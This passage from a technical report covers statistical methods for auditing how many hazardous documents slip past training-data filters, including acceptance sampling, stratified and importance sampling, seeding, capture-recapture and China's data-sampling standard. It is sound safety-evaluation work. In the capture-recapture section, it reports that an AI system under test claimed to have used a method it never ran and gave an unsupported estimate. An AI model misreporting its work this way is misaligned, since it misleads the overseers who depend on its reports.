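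Lowering both risks takes a larger sample. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give an example with lots of 1,000 pieces, where an inspector may accept a lot with 3% defective pieces at most 10% of the time. The inspector can meet this limit by checking 75 pieces and allowing no defects, or by checking 170 and allowing two. If the factory normally produces 0.45% defective pieces, the inspector rejects 29% of its lots with the smaller sample and 4% with the larger one. Dodge and Romig had inspectors check every piece in a rejected lot, so they checked an average of 340 pieces per lot with the smaller sample and 205 with the larger one.

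The current international standard for such plans is ISO 2859. Its main part, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), applies to a continuing series of lots from one producer and one process. Inspection becomes stricter when quality falls. This could suit a developer who screens a new web crawl every month. A corpus assembled once is an isolated lot, which a separate part of the standard covers. That part starts from the worst tolerable defect rate and usually keeps the consumer's risk below 10%.

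### Calculating the chance of acceptance

If the lot is much larger than the sample, the number of defects in the sample follows the binomial distribution. For a true defect rate *p*, the probability of finding exactly *d* defects is

P(*d*) = [*n*! / (*d*! (*n* − *d*)!)] × *p*^*d* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *d*).

Adding this up for every *d* from 0 to *c* gives the probability of acceptance. When *p* is very small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and is easier to use. With *m* = *np*, the number of defects expected in the sample,

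P(accept) = e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*^*c*/*c*!).

Neither formula includes the lot size, so a sample large enough for 10 billion documents is also large enough for 100 billion if the tolerable rate is the same.

### The rule of three

Under the simplest plan, reviewers accept the corpus only if the sample contains no target documents. If the residual rate of target documents is *p*, a random sample of *n* documents contains none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*). Setting this probability to 5% gives *np* = 2.996, or about 3. So if reviewers read *n* documents and find no target, they can say with 95% confidence that the residual rate is below 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

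If a random sample of *n* documents contains no errors, the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses this formula to show that an audit needs 2,995 documents without an error to establish a rate below 0.1%. The formula also applies to tests of finished models. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%.

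"95% confidence" here means that a corpus exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a corpus that has passed is 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on how often developers submit bad ones.

The staged filter described earlier left 49,400 target documents among 9.96 billion, a residual rate of about 5 in a million. Suppose the developer wants to show that the rate is under 10 in a million. In the example corpus, where 100 documents in a million were targets before screening, this means showing that recall is above 90%. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 300,000 documents and find no targets.

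The filter meets the requirement comfortably, but the corpus would probably fail the test. At a residual rate of 5 in a million, a sample of 300,000 contains 1.5 targets on average, and the probability of finding none, and so passing, is e^(−1.5), or 22%. To pass 95% of the time, the corpus would need a residual rate of about 0.17 in a million, which requires a screen with 99.8% recall.

### Keeping both risks low

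To avoid rejecting so many good corpora, the developer has to allow some targets in the sample and read more documents. NIST gives two equations for the sample size *n* and acceptance number *c*, one for each risk, which a computer can solve by trial and error. If a corpus with 5 targets per million documents should pass 95% of the time and one with 10 per million only 5% of the time, the smallest sample that works is about 3.14 million documents, with an acceptance number of 22. That sample would contain about 16 targets on average at the lower rate and 31 at the higher one.

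| True rate, per million documents | Chance of passing: 300,000 documents, *c* = 0 | Chance of passing: 3.14 million documents, *c* = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 22% | 95% |
| 6 | 17% | 80% |
| 7.5 | 11% | 43% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.2% | nearly 0 |

Both plans protect the public equally well against a corpus at 10 in a million. The larger sample mainly protects the developer.

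This protection is expensive if people read the documents. At one minute per document, 300,000 documents take 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, and 3.14 million take 26 working years. At $100 an hour, reading the larger sample would cost $5.2 million, while training a 70-billion-parameter model on the corpus costs about $8 million.

A better screen allows the test to use a smaller sample. If the developer expects a residual rate of 1 in a million, a sample of 630,000 documents with an acceptance number of 2 keeps both risks at or below 5%.

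### Stopping early

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a method that often lets reviewers decide before they would have finished a fixed sample, without increasing either risk. After each document, they calculate how many times more likely their results so far would be at the bad rate than at the good one. With both risks at 5%, they reject the corpus when this ratio reaches 19 and accept it when it falls to 1/19.

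For rates of 5 and 10 in a million, each target document doubles the ratio and each clean document lowers it very slightly. The rule then becomes simple to apply:

- Accept the corpus after 589,000 documents without a target. Each target found adds another 139,000 documents to this number.
- Reject the corpus when the number of targets reaches 4.25 plus one for every 139,000 documents read. Five targets in the first 100,000 documents are therefore enough.

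The sequential test takes about 1.7 million documents on average if the true rate is 5 in a million and 1.4 million if it is 10, by the standard approximations in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. The fixed plan takes 3.14 million at either rate. The savings of 45% and 56% are close to the 51% that Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated for an idealised test with the same risks in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same risks needs fewer observations on average at those two rates.

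The advantage is smaller when the true rate lies between the two, because the evidence then takes longer to favour either one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that a sequential test can then need more observations on average than a fixed sample. In this example the average peaks at roughly 2.5 million documents, still below the fixed sample's 3.14 million, but a single test could run much longer. The developer should therefore set a maximum in advance and include its effect when calculating the risks.

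Reviewers also have to choose the stopping rule before they see any results. Suppose they plan to read 300,000 documents and allow no targets, but they find one. They might then extend the sample to 474,000 documents, the right size for a plan that allows one target. Either plan alone has a 5% chance of accepting a corpus with 10 targets per million documents, but switching between them raises that chance to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more. Dodge and Romig offer a legitimate version, double sampling, in which the inspector takes a second sample if the first gives an unclear result. They fix both sample sizes and both acceptance numbers beforehand, so the calculated risk already accounts for the second sample.

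### What happens after a rejection

In a factory, inspectors can check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. Dodge and Romig calculated what this does to the goods that leave the factory. If every lot arrives with a defect rate *p* and contains *N* items, the average rate after inspection is

average outgoing quality = *p* × P(accept) × (*N* − *n*) / *N*.

This average is low when the incoming goods are good, and also when they are very bad, because inspectors then reject and clean nearly every lot. It peaks in between, and a buyer can rely on the average never exceeding that peak. For NIST's plan with 52 items, the peak is 3.7%, which occurs when 6% of incoming items are defective. For the plan with 300,000 documents and no targets allowed, it would be 1.2 in a million.

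A developer can't rely on that figure, because nobody can clean a rejected corpus completely. The developer would normally run a better classifier over it, which would also miss some targets. A corpus with 100 targets in a million would almost certainly fail the test, but if the better classifier then removed 80% of them, 20 in a million would remain, which is twice the limit.

The corpus therefore needs another test after the second screen, with a new sample. Testing the old sample again would be useless, since reviewers have already found its targets and the developer has presumably deleted them. Repeated testing gives a bad corpus more chances to pass. If the new screens leave the rate at 10 in a million, the corpus has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. An auditor should ask how many tests the corpus failed before it passed.

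Sampling is a poor way to check for material that must not be in the corpus at all. If the corpus contains only one illegal document, reviewers would have to read 95% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of finding it. Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may not suit vital requirements when inspectors can check every item. A developer can check every item for known abuse images by comparing hashes.

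### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Dodge and Romig made the same assumption, which is more reasonable for a lamp that either meets its specification or doesn't. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard has a clause on inspection errors.

False alarms distort the result most when targets are rare. If reviewers wrongly flag one clean document in 1,000, a sample of 3.14 million produces about 3,100 false alarms, along with about 16 real targets if the true rate is 5 in a million. The acceptance number is 22, so every corpus would fail, even one with no targets.

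The flags therefore need a second review, which also makes the test much cheaper because a large language model can do the first reading. At the prices used earlier, running a 70-billion-parameter model over the 3.14 million documents would cost less than $1,000, or a few times that if it ran inefficiently. Experts who spent five minutes on each of the roughly 3,160 flagged documents would need about 260 hours, or $26,000 at $100 an hour.

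The experts have to be very accurate too. If they mistook 1% of the false alarms for targets, they would add about 31 to the count, which would usually be enough on its own to reject the corpus. Even if they mistook only one false alarm in 1,000, a corpus with 5 targets per million documents would pass 80% of the time instead of 95%. It would be sensible to have two experts judge each flagged document separately and discuss any that either calls a target.

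Missed targets have the opposite effect and are harder to notice. If the first reading catches only 80% of the targets in the sample, a corpus at 10 in a million passes 31% of the time instead of 5%. Increasing the sample to 3.9 million documents, which is the planned size divided by 0.8, restores the original risks.

The developer has to know how many targets the reviewers miss. Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a drug trial reports no adverse events. A developer can measure the reviewers' thoroughness by mixing known targets into their queue without telling them. The result will be too optimistic if the known targets are easier to recognise than the ones that got through the screen. They probably are, because a classifier has already passed the remaining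 targets as harmless.

### China's sampling rules for training data

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), applies random sampling to training data. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is mainly for services that could shape public opinion, and it supports their registration with the government. Developers must filter all their training data for "illegal and unhealthy" content, which covers 29 types of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement.

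An appendix, marked as being for reference, describes how an assessor can check the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, the assessor

- draws at least 4,000 items at random and has people check them, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks;
- checks at least 10% of the data by machine, using tools such as keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% must be free of them.

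The assessor also checks at least 4,000 items drawn from all the training data for personal information. An item may contain it only if the person concerned has consented or the law allows its use on other grounds.

The manual content check has a sample size of 4,000 and an acceptance number of 160. The check for personal information has an acceptance number of zero, and an item is unacceptable if it contains personal information without consent or another legal basis. The table gives the chance that a corpus passes each check if reviewers make no mistakes.

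| True share of unacceptable items | Expected in 4,000 items | Passes manual content check | Passes personal information check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% | nearly 0 |
| 4% | 160 | 52% | nearly 0 |
| 3% | 120 | more than 99.9% | nearly 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | nearly 100% | 67% |

The manual check reliably distinguishes a corpus with 3% unacceptable content from one with 5%, as it was designed to do. That may be useful for a broad category such as discriminatory text, but the check is nearly worthless for rare hazards. The example corpus would pass even before screening, because the sample would contain 0.4 target documents on average and the assessor would allow 160.

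The check for personal information is far stricter. To pass it 95% of the time, a corpus can have at most one unacceptable document in about 78,000. Many web pages contain names, so a corpus of web text would almost certainly fail unless assessors accepted some other legal basis for using nearly all of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures when its AI companies compete so fiercely. Even if a corpus passed with no unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.075%, so the example corpus could still contain up to 7.5 million unacceptable documents.

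### Checking a corpus with its own filter

In the example corpus, the machine check would cover a billion documents, so the result would depend almost entirely on the classifier rather than on chance. With a perfect classifier, a corpus with 3%, 4% or 5% unacceptable content would fail, and one with 1 in 10,000 would pass. But a classifier that found only 45% of the unacceptable documents and raised no false alarms would flag 1.8% of a corpus that was 4% unacceptable, and the corpus would pass. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean documents, even a completely clean corpus would fail.

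The Standardization Administration of China lists keywords and classifiers as tools for both filtering the data and checking it afterwards, and its rules don't require the developer to use different ones for the check. If the developer ran the whole filter again with the same settings, the corpus would pass however many targets the filter had missed, because the filter has already removed every document that it flags. In the example corpus, repeating both stages would find none of the 49,400 missed targets. A second run could reveal a software fault, such as a batch of files that the filter skipped, but it provides no evidence about recall. Running the classifier alone on every document could find some of the targets that the blocklist missed, but none of those that the classifier had already passed.

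A different classifier is a better reviewer, though it may share some of the first one's weaknesses, especially if it learned from the same labels. In the tests by Maini and colleagues described earlier, a prompted language model found 89% of all unsafe texts but, by the published counts, only about 78% of those that their smaller classifier had missed. A developer who uses a second classifier as the reviewer should therefore measure its recall on targets that the first one missed. People reading a random sample may share fewer of the classifiers' weaknesses, particularly if they didn't write the original labels.

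### Dividing a corpus into lots

Dodge and Romig recommend that all items in a lot come from a common source and that inspectors avoid combining batches likely to differ in quality. A web corpus is far from meeting these conditions because it mixes scientific papers, forum posts, computer code and shop pages, and its target documents are probably concentrated in a few of these sources.

Clustering invalidates the formulas only if reviewers draw documents in groups, instead of drawing each one separately and at random from the whole corpus. Developers store a corpus in many files, and reading a few whole files is easier than picking single documents from all of them. Suppose the example corpus is stored in 10 million files of 1,000 documents each, with a residual rate of 10 in a million. If the targets come in groups of ten, only one file in 1,000 contains any. Reviewers who read 300 whole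 files would read 300,000 documents, but the corpus would pass 74% of the time, compared with 5% if they drew the same number of documents separately. They would have to read 3,000 files, or 3 million documents, to lower the pass rate to 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* similarly warns that shared authorship can make audit documents too alike for the binomial formula.

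Even with random sampling, an average over the whole corpus can hide one bad source. Suppose a forum supplies 0.1% of the documents and one in 1,000 of its posts is a target. The forum adds only 1 in a million to the overall rate, but it contains 10,000 targets. That is perhaps enough to teach a model a good deal about one subject. A random sample of 300,000 documents would include about 300 from the forum and have a 26% chance of including at least one of its targets. If the developer tested the forum as a separate lot, a sample of 3,000 posts would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

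The Chinese standard also requires developers to sample each source before and after collecting data from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. The requirement itself sets no sample size, although the result depends heavily on it. If the developer checked 100 items and allowed five bad ones, a source with 8% bad content would pass 18% of the time. An earlier draft of a companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), would have developers record where every document came from, which would make it much easier to test sources separately.

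Testing every source to the same standard would take too much reading. A smaller lot doesn't need a smaller sample, so showing that each of 20 lots is below 10 in a million takes 20 samples of 300,000 documents. More tests also make a wrong rejection more likely. If each of 20 good lots has a 5% chance of failing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A developer can set looser limits for small lots, since a source that supplies 1% of the corpus and has a rate below 100 in a million adds at most 1 in a million to the overall rate. Showing that a lot is below 100 in a million takes only 30,000 documents. The developer can also sample some sources more heavily than others and weight the results.

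A developer can also define lots by how the filter treated the documents. In the example corpus, the 9.2 billion documents that the blocklist never flagged contain about 2 targets per million documents, while the 759 million that the classifier returned to the corpus contain about 39 per million.

If the developer tests 300,000 documents from each lot and rejects any lot in which a target is found, the lot of documents that the blocklist never flagged has a 52% chance of passing, and the lot of returned documents has almost none. Reviewers would find a target in the returned lot after about 26,000 documents on average. The developer would then know to improve the classifier or lower its threshold, and that only the returned documents, 8% of the corpus, need screening again. If a better classifier removed 90% of the targets among them, the corpus's residual rate would fall from 5 to 2.3 in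 a million.

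## Estimating how much got through

An acceptance test shows only whether a corpus meets a limit. A developer comparing two screens, or an auditor checking a claim of 95% recall, needs to estimate how many target documents a screen missed.

### Why recall is harder to measure than precision

The staged filter described earlier removed about 41 million documents from the example corpus, of which 950,600 were targets. A random sample of 4,000 removed documents would contain about 93 targets, enough for a fair estimate of precision. But a random sample of 4,000 kept documents would contain only 0.02 targets on average.

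Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, work out how many labels it takes to estimate recall from a random sample of the unscreened corpus. For recall *r*, base rate *b* and a desired standard error *w*,

labels = *r*(1 − *r*) / (*b* × *w*²).

Estimating a recall of 95% with a standard error of one percentage point would require 4.75 million labels in the example corpus, compared with 475 if every document in it were a target.

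Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels on removed documents, however many are read, can't put any useful limit on the number of targets the classifier missed. Two corpora could have identical removed documents even if the kept documents include no targets in one corpus and are all targets in the other. The removed documents would have the same labels in both, so no calculation based on those labels could tell the two corpora apart.

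They also prove that ruling out *m* misses among *N* kept documents takes on the order of *N*/*m* labels if the method has to be reliable wherever the misses are. To rule out 50,000 misses among the 9.96 billion kept documents, with both risks at 5%, reviewers would need at least 179,000 labels on average, even if they chose each document based on the previous ones. Simple random sampling needs about 597,000. Far fewer than 179,000 labels are enough only if reviewers assume something about where the misses are or what they look like.

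### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the kept documents into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. If a stratum has *N* documents and reviewers find *k* targets in a sample of *n*, the stratum contains an estimated *N* × *k*/*n* misses. The sum of these estimates across all strata is the estimated total.

The staged filter has already split the example corpus into documents the blocklist never escalated and documents the classifier returned. The table shows a typical result of reviewing 500,000 documents from each group.

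| | Returned by the classifier | Never escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 759 million | 9.2 billion |
| True number of misses | 29,400 | 20,000 |
| Targets found in 500,000 reviews | 19 | 1 |
| Estimated misses | 28,800 | 18,400 |
| 95% upper bound on misses | 42,000 | 87,000 |

The estimated total of about 47,000 is close to the true 49,400, but only by luck. About a third of the time, reviewers would find no targets among the never-escalated documents, and the estimate would be 29,000. If they found three, it would be 84,000.

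Most of the uncertainty comes from the blocklist's misses, although the classifier missed more targets. For both upper bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each must hold with 97.5% confidence, which raises them to about 45,000 and 103,000, or 148,000 in total. If the developer knows the number of removed targets accurately, recall is at least 950,600 / (950,600 + 148,000), or about 87%, compared with a best estimate of 95%.

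These are exact binomial bounds. Unlike many common approximations, they remain valid when reviewers find very few targets. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports that confidence intervals for classifiers failed mostly on imbalanced test sets. The bootstrap, a popular method, draws repeatedly from the data already collected, so if the sample contains no targets, it gives an interval from zero to zero.

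*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratified sampling for reporting recall under European law. It notes that a poor classifier can make the strata less useful but can't bias the estimate, because people make the final decisions. Its advice to spend few reviews on strata where violations are very rare would be a mistake here, because the stratum with the lower rate, the never-escalated group, is twelve times as large as the other. A million reviews give the most precise estimate when each stratum's share is proportional to the square root of the product of its documents and its misses, which puts about 742,000 reviews in the never-escalated group.

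Even this ideal division only reduces the standard error to 18,000 misses, from 22,000 for a uniform sample of the same size. Better strata would help more. Suppose 18,000 of the blocklist's 20,000 misses were in 500 million documents that contain exactly one listed term. Making those documents a third stratum could reduce the standard error to about 12,000. A developer doesn't know these numbers in advance but can estimate them roughly from a small pilot sample.

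### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each document its own chance of selection, usually based on a classifier's score. Reviewers see more of the suspicious documents, and each target they find counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If document *i* has probability *p*ᵢ on each of *n* draws, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a target and 0 otherwise,

estimated misses = (1/*n*) × Σ *y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ.

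Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates what share of views go to content that breaks the rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (score^γ + ε).

The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of being sampled. Someone screening a corpus could replace views with the number of times the model will train on each document. At Pinterest, samples drawn using the scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples drawn using views alone.

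The exponent γ sets how strongly the scores influence selection. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Achieving the same reduction with γ at 0 would take more than three times as many labels. Raising γ to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few targets with low scores then had a large effect on the estimate.

Targets that the classifier confidently scores as harmless are the main danger for a corpus audit. Suppose 40,000 of the 49,400 missed targets are among the 100 million kept documents with the highest scores, and the classifier is confident that the other 9,400 are harmless. An auditor draws a random sample of a million documents, weighted so that about 900,000 come from the high-scoring group. The sample will contain about 360 targets from that group and usually none from the rest. When it contains none from the rest, the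 estimate will be about 40,000, with an apparent margin of error of only about 4,000. In roughly one audit in eleven, reviewers will find a low-scoring target, which counts as 98,600 documents and raises the estimate to about 139,000.

The estimate would be correct on average over many audits, but a developer runs only one, and it will probably give a figure that looks precise but is a fifth too low. The developer could detect this problem by calculating an exact upper bound for the low-scoring documents separately. If a review of 100,000 of those documents found no targets, the group could still contain up to 295,000 of them.

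Using scores from the classifier that did the screening makes this worse, because the kept documents include those it misclassified with high confidence. A different classifier is safer, but the developer has to run it on all the kept documents, which would cost about $15,000 by the earlier estimate.

If a reviewer wrongly labels one low-scoring document a target, that mistake also adds 98,600 to the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues see a suspicious rise, they send the items that most affect the result to experts.

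Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods by dividing the data into strata and using importance sampling within each. On a breast cancer dataset, where the scores were a poor guide to the classifier's errors, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than simple random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On the Digits dataset, importance sampling alone was 3.44 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combination was 2.20 times as efficient. The lowest error rate in their six datasets was 0.44%, about 900 times the residual rate in the example corpus, so the gains may not carry over to it.

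*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* describes a more aggressive approach for rare targets, which samples only from the range of scores likely to contain them. This saves many labels if the scores are good. But in a corpus that a classifier has already screened, it would skip the documents most in need of checking.

### Elusion tests in legal discovery

Parties to a lawsuit may have to search millions of files for documents relevant to the case. To check a search, lawyers sample the documents it discarded. The share of relevant documents in the discarded pile is called elusion. If the search found *F* relevant documents and discarded *D* documents with an elusion of *E*,

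recall = *F* / (*F* + *E* × *D*).

A search can have low elusion and still have low recall. If it finds 10,000 relevant documents and discards 980,000 with an elusion of 1%, it has missed 9,800, almost half of the relevant documents.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the legal field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin is far too wide for rare targets. Even before screening, a sample of that size from the example corpus would contain no targets 79% of the time.

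Legal searches have a long record of disappointing recall. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), Blair and Maron tested a search system that held about 350,000 pages and found that it retrieved less than 20% of the relevant documents, although the lawyers had wanted at least 75%. According to Salton (1986), precision in the same test averaged about 75%, so people reading the results saw mostly relevant documents and had little reason to suspect that most of the relevant documents were missing.

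Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, accuse sellers of legal search tools of exaggerating recall by measuring only the software, and not the keyword search before it or the manual review after it. In their example, steps with recalls of 70%, 80% and 75% together find only 42% of the relevant documents. A developer who filters a corpus in stages would make the same mistake by reporting only the classifier's recall. Grossman and Cormack also object to reviewers knowing how the software classified a document, because this can influence their judgment.

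A sample of 2,400 documents gives a much wider margin of error for recall than the two points it gives for elusion, because recall is calculated only from the relevant documents in the sample. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the sample contains about 24 relevant documents, and a measured recall of 80% has a margin of about 16 points. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that relying on a single estimate can lead people to accept a seriously incomplete search.

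Grossman and Cormack argue that nobody can measure the recall of an individual search precisely, so recall is useful only for comparing methods under the same conditions. One reason is that experts disagree about relevance. An expert who reviews a whole collection will score only about 65% on both recall and precision when measured against another expert's labels. A narrow definition of hazardous text should produce better agreement, but a recall of 99% would mean little if two experts agreed on only 80% of the targets.

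### Seeding the corpus with known targets

A developer can add known targets to the corpus before screening and count how many the screen removes, instead of searching for missed ones. If the screen removes 950 of 1,000 added targets, the estimated recall is 95%, with an exact binomial 95% lower confidence bound of about 93.7%. Random sampling would require millions of labels to reach the same precision.

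The estimate assumes that the screen is as likely to catch a seed as any other target. The binomial calculation that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use for this kind of test requires a random sample of all the targets. Targets that the screen has already found are not a random sample, and neither are papers chosen as clear examples.

Suppose half the targets in a corpus are papers and half are forum posts, and the screen catches 98% of the papers and 60% of the posts. Its recall is 79%, but a test with seeds taken only from papers would estimate it at 98%. EleutherAI's test of its blocklist, described earlier, had a similar weakness because it could measure recall only on papers and rewrites of papers.

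Seeds are more useful for finding particular weaknesses. A developer can add the same content in several forms, such as a paper, a forum post, a French translation and a badly scanned page, then report recall for each. This shows which kinds of document the screen misses, but not how common those kinds are in the corpus. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call such checks stress tests and give spelling variants and paraphrases as examples.

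The seeds should go in before deduplication and all other processing, so that they also reveal software faults. People who tune the filter shouldn't see the seeds. The developer has to record where they are and delete any that survive, or the test will add hazardous text to the training data.

### Known-item tests

A developer can also test recall with documents already in the corpus whose subject is known from their source. *Essential-Web v1.0* used this method to compare ways of finding mathematics and programming pages. Essential AI chose 42 websites where people judged at least 90% of the content to be mathematics. A sample of 104.6 million web documents contained 16,199 pages from those sites, and recall was the share of these pages that a filter selected.

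| Filter for mathematics | Recall | Share of all documents selected |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, threshold 0.5 | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| fastText, threshold 0.1 | 98.5% | 47.9% |
| Subject labels from a 32-billion-parameter model | 98.0% | 0.5% |

Essential AI wanted to keep the pages it selected, whereas a hazard screen would delete them. A developer who used fastText for a hazard screen would have to delete nearly half the corpus to reach 98.5% recall. Recall means little without the share of documents selected, because a filter that selects everything has 100% recall. The fastText classifier for programming pages selected 6.4% of the documents but found only 25.2% of the known pages. These classifiers were simple baselines, and a better-trained one might do much better.

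The method uses real web pages and takes very little labelling. But pages on a site devoted to mathematics may be easier to recognise than a proof in the middle of a forum thread. Pages from one site also resemble each other, so 16,199 pages from 42 sites give much less information than 16,199 independent ones. Reporting recall for each site would show how much it varies.

Suitable sites may be hard to find for hazardous knowledge, because a developer who knew of a site devoted to making weapons would probably have blocked its address already. Its pages would still make a good test if the developer left them in the corpus until after screening and hid their addresses from the classifier.

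### Capture-recapture

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many in a later catch have marks. The same calculation works with two detectors. If detector A finds *a* targets, detector B finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same documents,

estimated total = *a* × *b* / *c*.

The share of B's targets that A also finds, *c*/*b*, estimates A's recall. People have to check the flagged documents first, because false alarms would distort all three counts.

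The formula assumes that the detectors miss targets independently. Suppose 100,000 of the million targets in the example corpus are in French and neither detector recognises them. Among the other 900,000, A finds 90% and B finds 80%, independently. A then finds 810,000 and B finds 720,000, with 648,000 found by both. The estimated total is 900,000, which leaves out all the French targets. A's recall appears to be 90% but is 81%.

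The two tests that Maini and colleagues combined, described earlier, show how large this error can be. From the overlap between the tests, capture-recapture would estimate that about 1.5% of unsafe texts got past both. According to the labels used as the standard, 4.9% did.

Using several detectors that work in different ways can help estimate how many targets were missed. Chao's estimator calculates the total by adding *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) to the number of targets found, where *f*₁ is the number found by exactly one detector and *f*₂ the number found by exactly two. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applied it to a committee of classifiers. The estimates fluctuated drastically until several members had found the same documents. Adding detectors can't reveal a kind of document that all of them miss.

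Repeated random draws come closer than detectors to meeting the assumptions of capture-recapture. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) includes a test in which an AI system has to estimate how many unique documents a source of pretraining data holds. In one attempt, the system drew 450 times and saw 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. Chao's formula gives 391 + 336² / (2 × 51), or about 1,500 documents. In an earlier attempt, the system named capture-recapture as its method but never ran it, and its estimate had no data behind it. An auditor should therefore ask for the overlap counts as well as the estimate.

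### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines machine labels on a large number of documents with human labels on a few. Let *g* be the machine's label for a document and *z* the human's, with 1 for a target and 0 for a clean document. The estimated share of targets is

λ × (average *g* in the machine-labelled sample) + (average of *z* − λ*g* in the human-labelled sample).

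When λ is 1, this estimate is the machine's estimate plus a correction for its average error. When λ is 0, it uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's labels are biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. People have to label a random sample of the same population that the machine labels.

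Skipping the correction is risky. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, confidence intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value. One of the uses listed in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) is estimating how common a disease is, a problem much like estimating a residual rate.

The method is much less useful when targets are very rare. With plenty of machine labels and the best λ, the share of human labels the method saves is roughly the machine's recall times its precision. A machine that finds 80% of the missed targets with 50% precision would save 40%. But if a machine with the same recall wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000, its precision on the kept documents in the example corpus is 0.4%, and the saving is 0.3%. Setting λ to 1 would then make the variance about 200 times as large as with human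 labels alone.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using predictions only where they are informative can reduce the variance further. A developer might, for example, use machine labels for scientific papers and ignore them for forum posts.

This method doesn't solve the problem of finding targets that the machine misses. A random sample of 10,000 kept documents contains 0.05 targets on average, so human labelers would almost never find one. The usual confidence intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which fails with so few targets. The method is better suited to documents that a second detector has flagged, where targets are more common, but the developer still has to sample the rest separately.

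### What an outside auditor can verify

What an auditor can check depends on what the developer is willing to share.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model only | How well it answers questions about the target | How many target documents the screen missed |
| Scores for every document | How much text the screen removed, by source and threshold | Which kept documents are targets |
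| Random sample of removed documents | Precision and the number of targets removed | The number of misses |
| Random samples of removed and kept documents | A lower bound on recall | Small clusters of misses |
| Whole corpus and working filter | Results of seeding, other detectors and known-item tests | Kinds of target nobody tested for |

A filtered model's test scores are hard to interpret without a matching unfiltered model to compare them with. EleutherAI could tell that its filter had an effect because its filtered models scored lower on biology tests than the unfiltered one. It published both kinds of model, so outsiders can repeat the comparison, but an auditor of a commercial model will rarely have an unfiltered version to test.

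With samples from both sides of the screen, an auditor can calculate the bound that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give for recall:

recall ≥ *L* / (*L* + *U*),

where *L* is the lower bound on the number of targets removed and *U* the upper bound on the number missed. The developer has to fix the filter before anyone sees the audit labels. If the audit leads to changes, the new filter needs fresh labels. Even learning only that a filter has failed gives the developer some information about the sample.

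The auditor also has to choose the sample, since a developer could leave out unfavorable documents. The developer can number the documents and give the auditor a cryptographic hash of each. The auditor then picks numbers at random and checks that the documents supplied match their hashes. The auditor can do this at the developer's offices if the text is too dangerous to share.

Good records let an auditor recalculate the result. For every run, Dobi and colleagues store which items they sampled, each item's weight and labels, and the versions of the prompt, policy and model used to label them. An auditor of a corpus would also need the training records, because even a perfect check of the screened files doesn't show that the developer trained the model on only those files.
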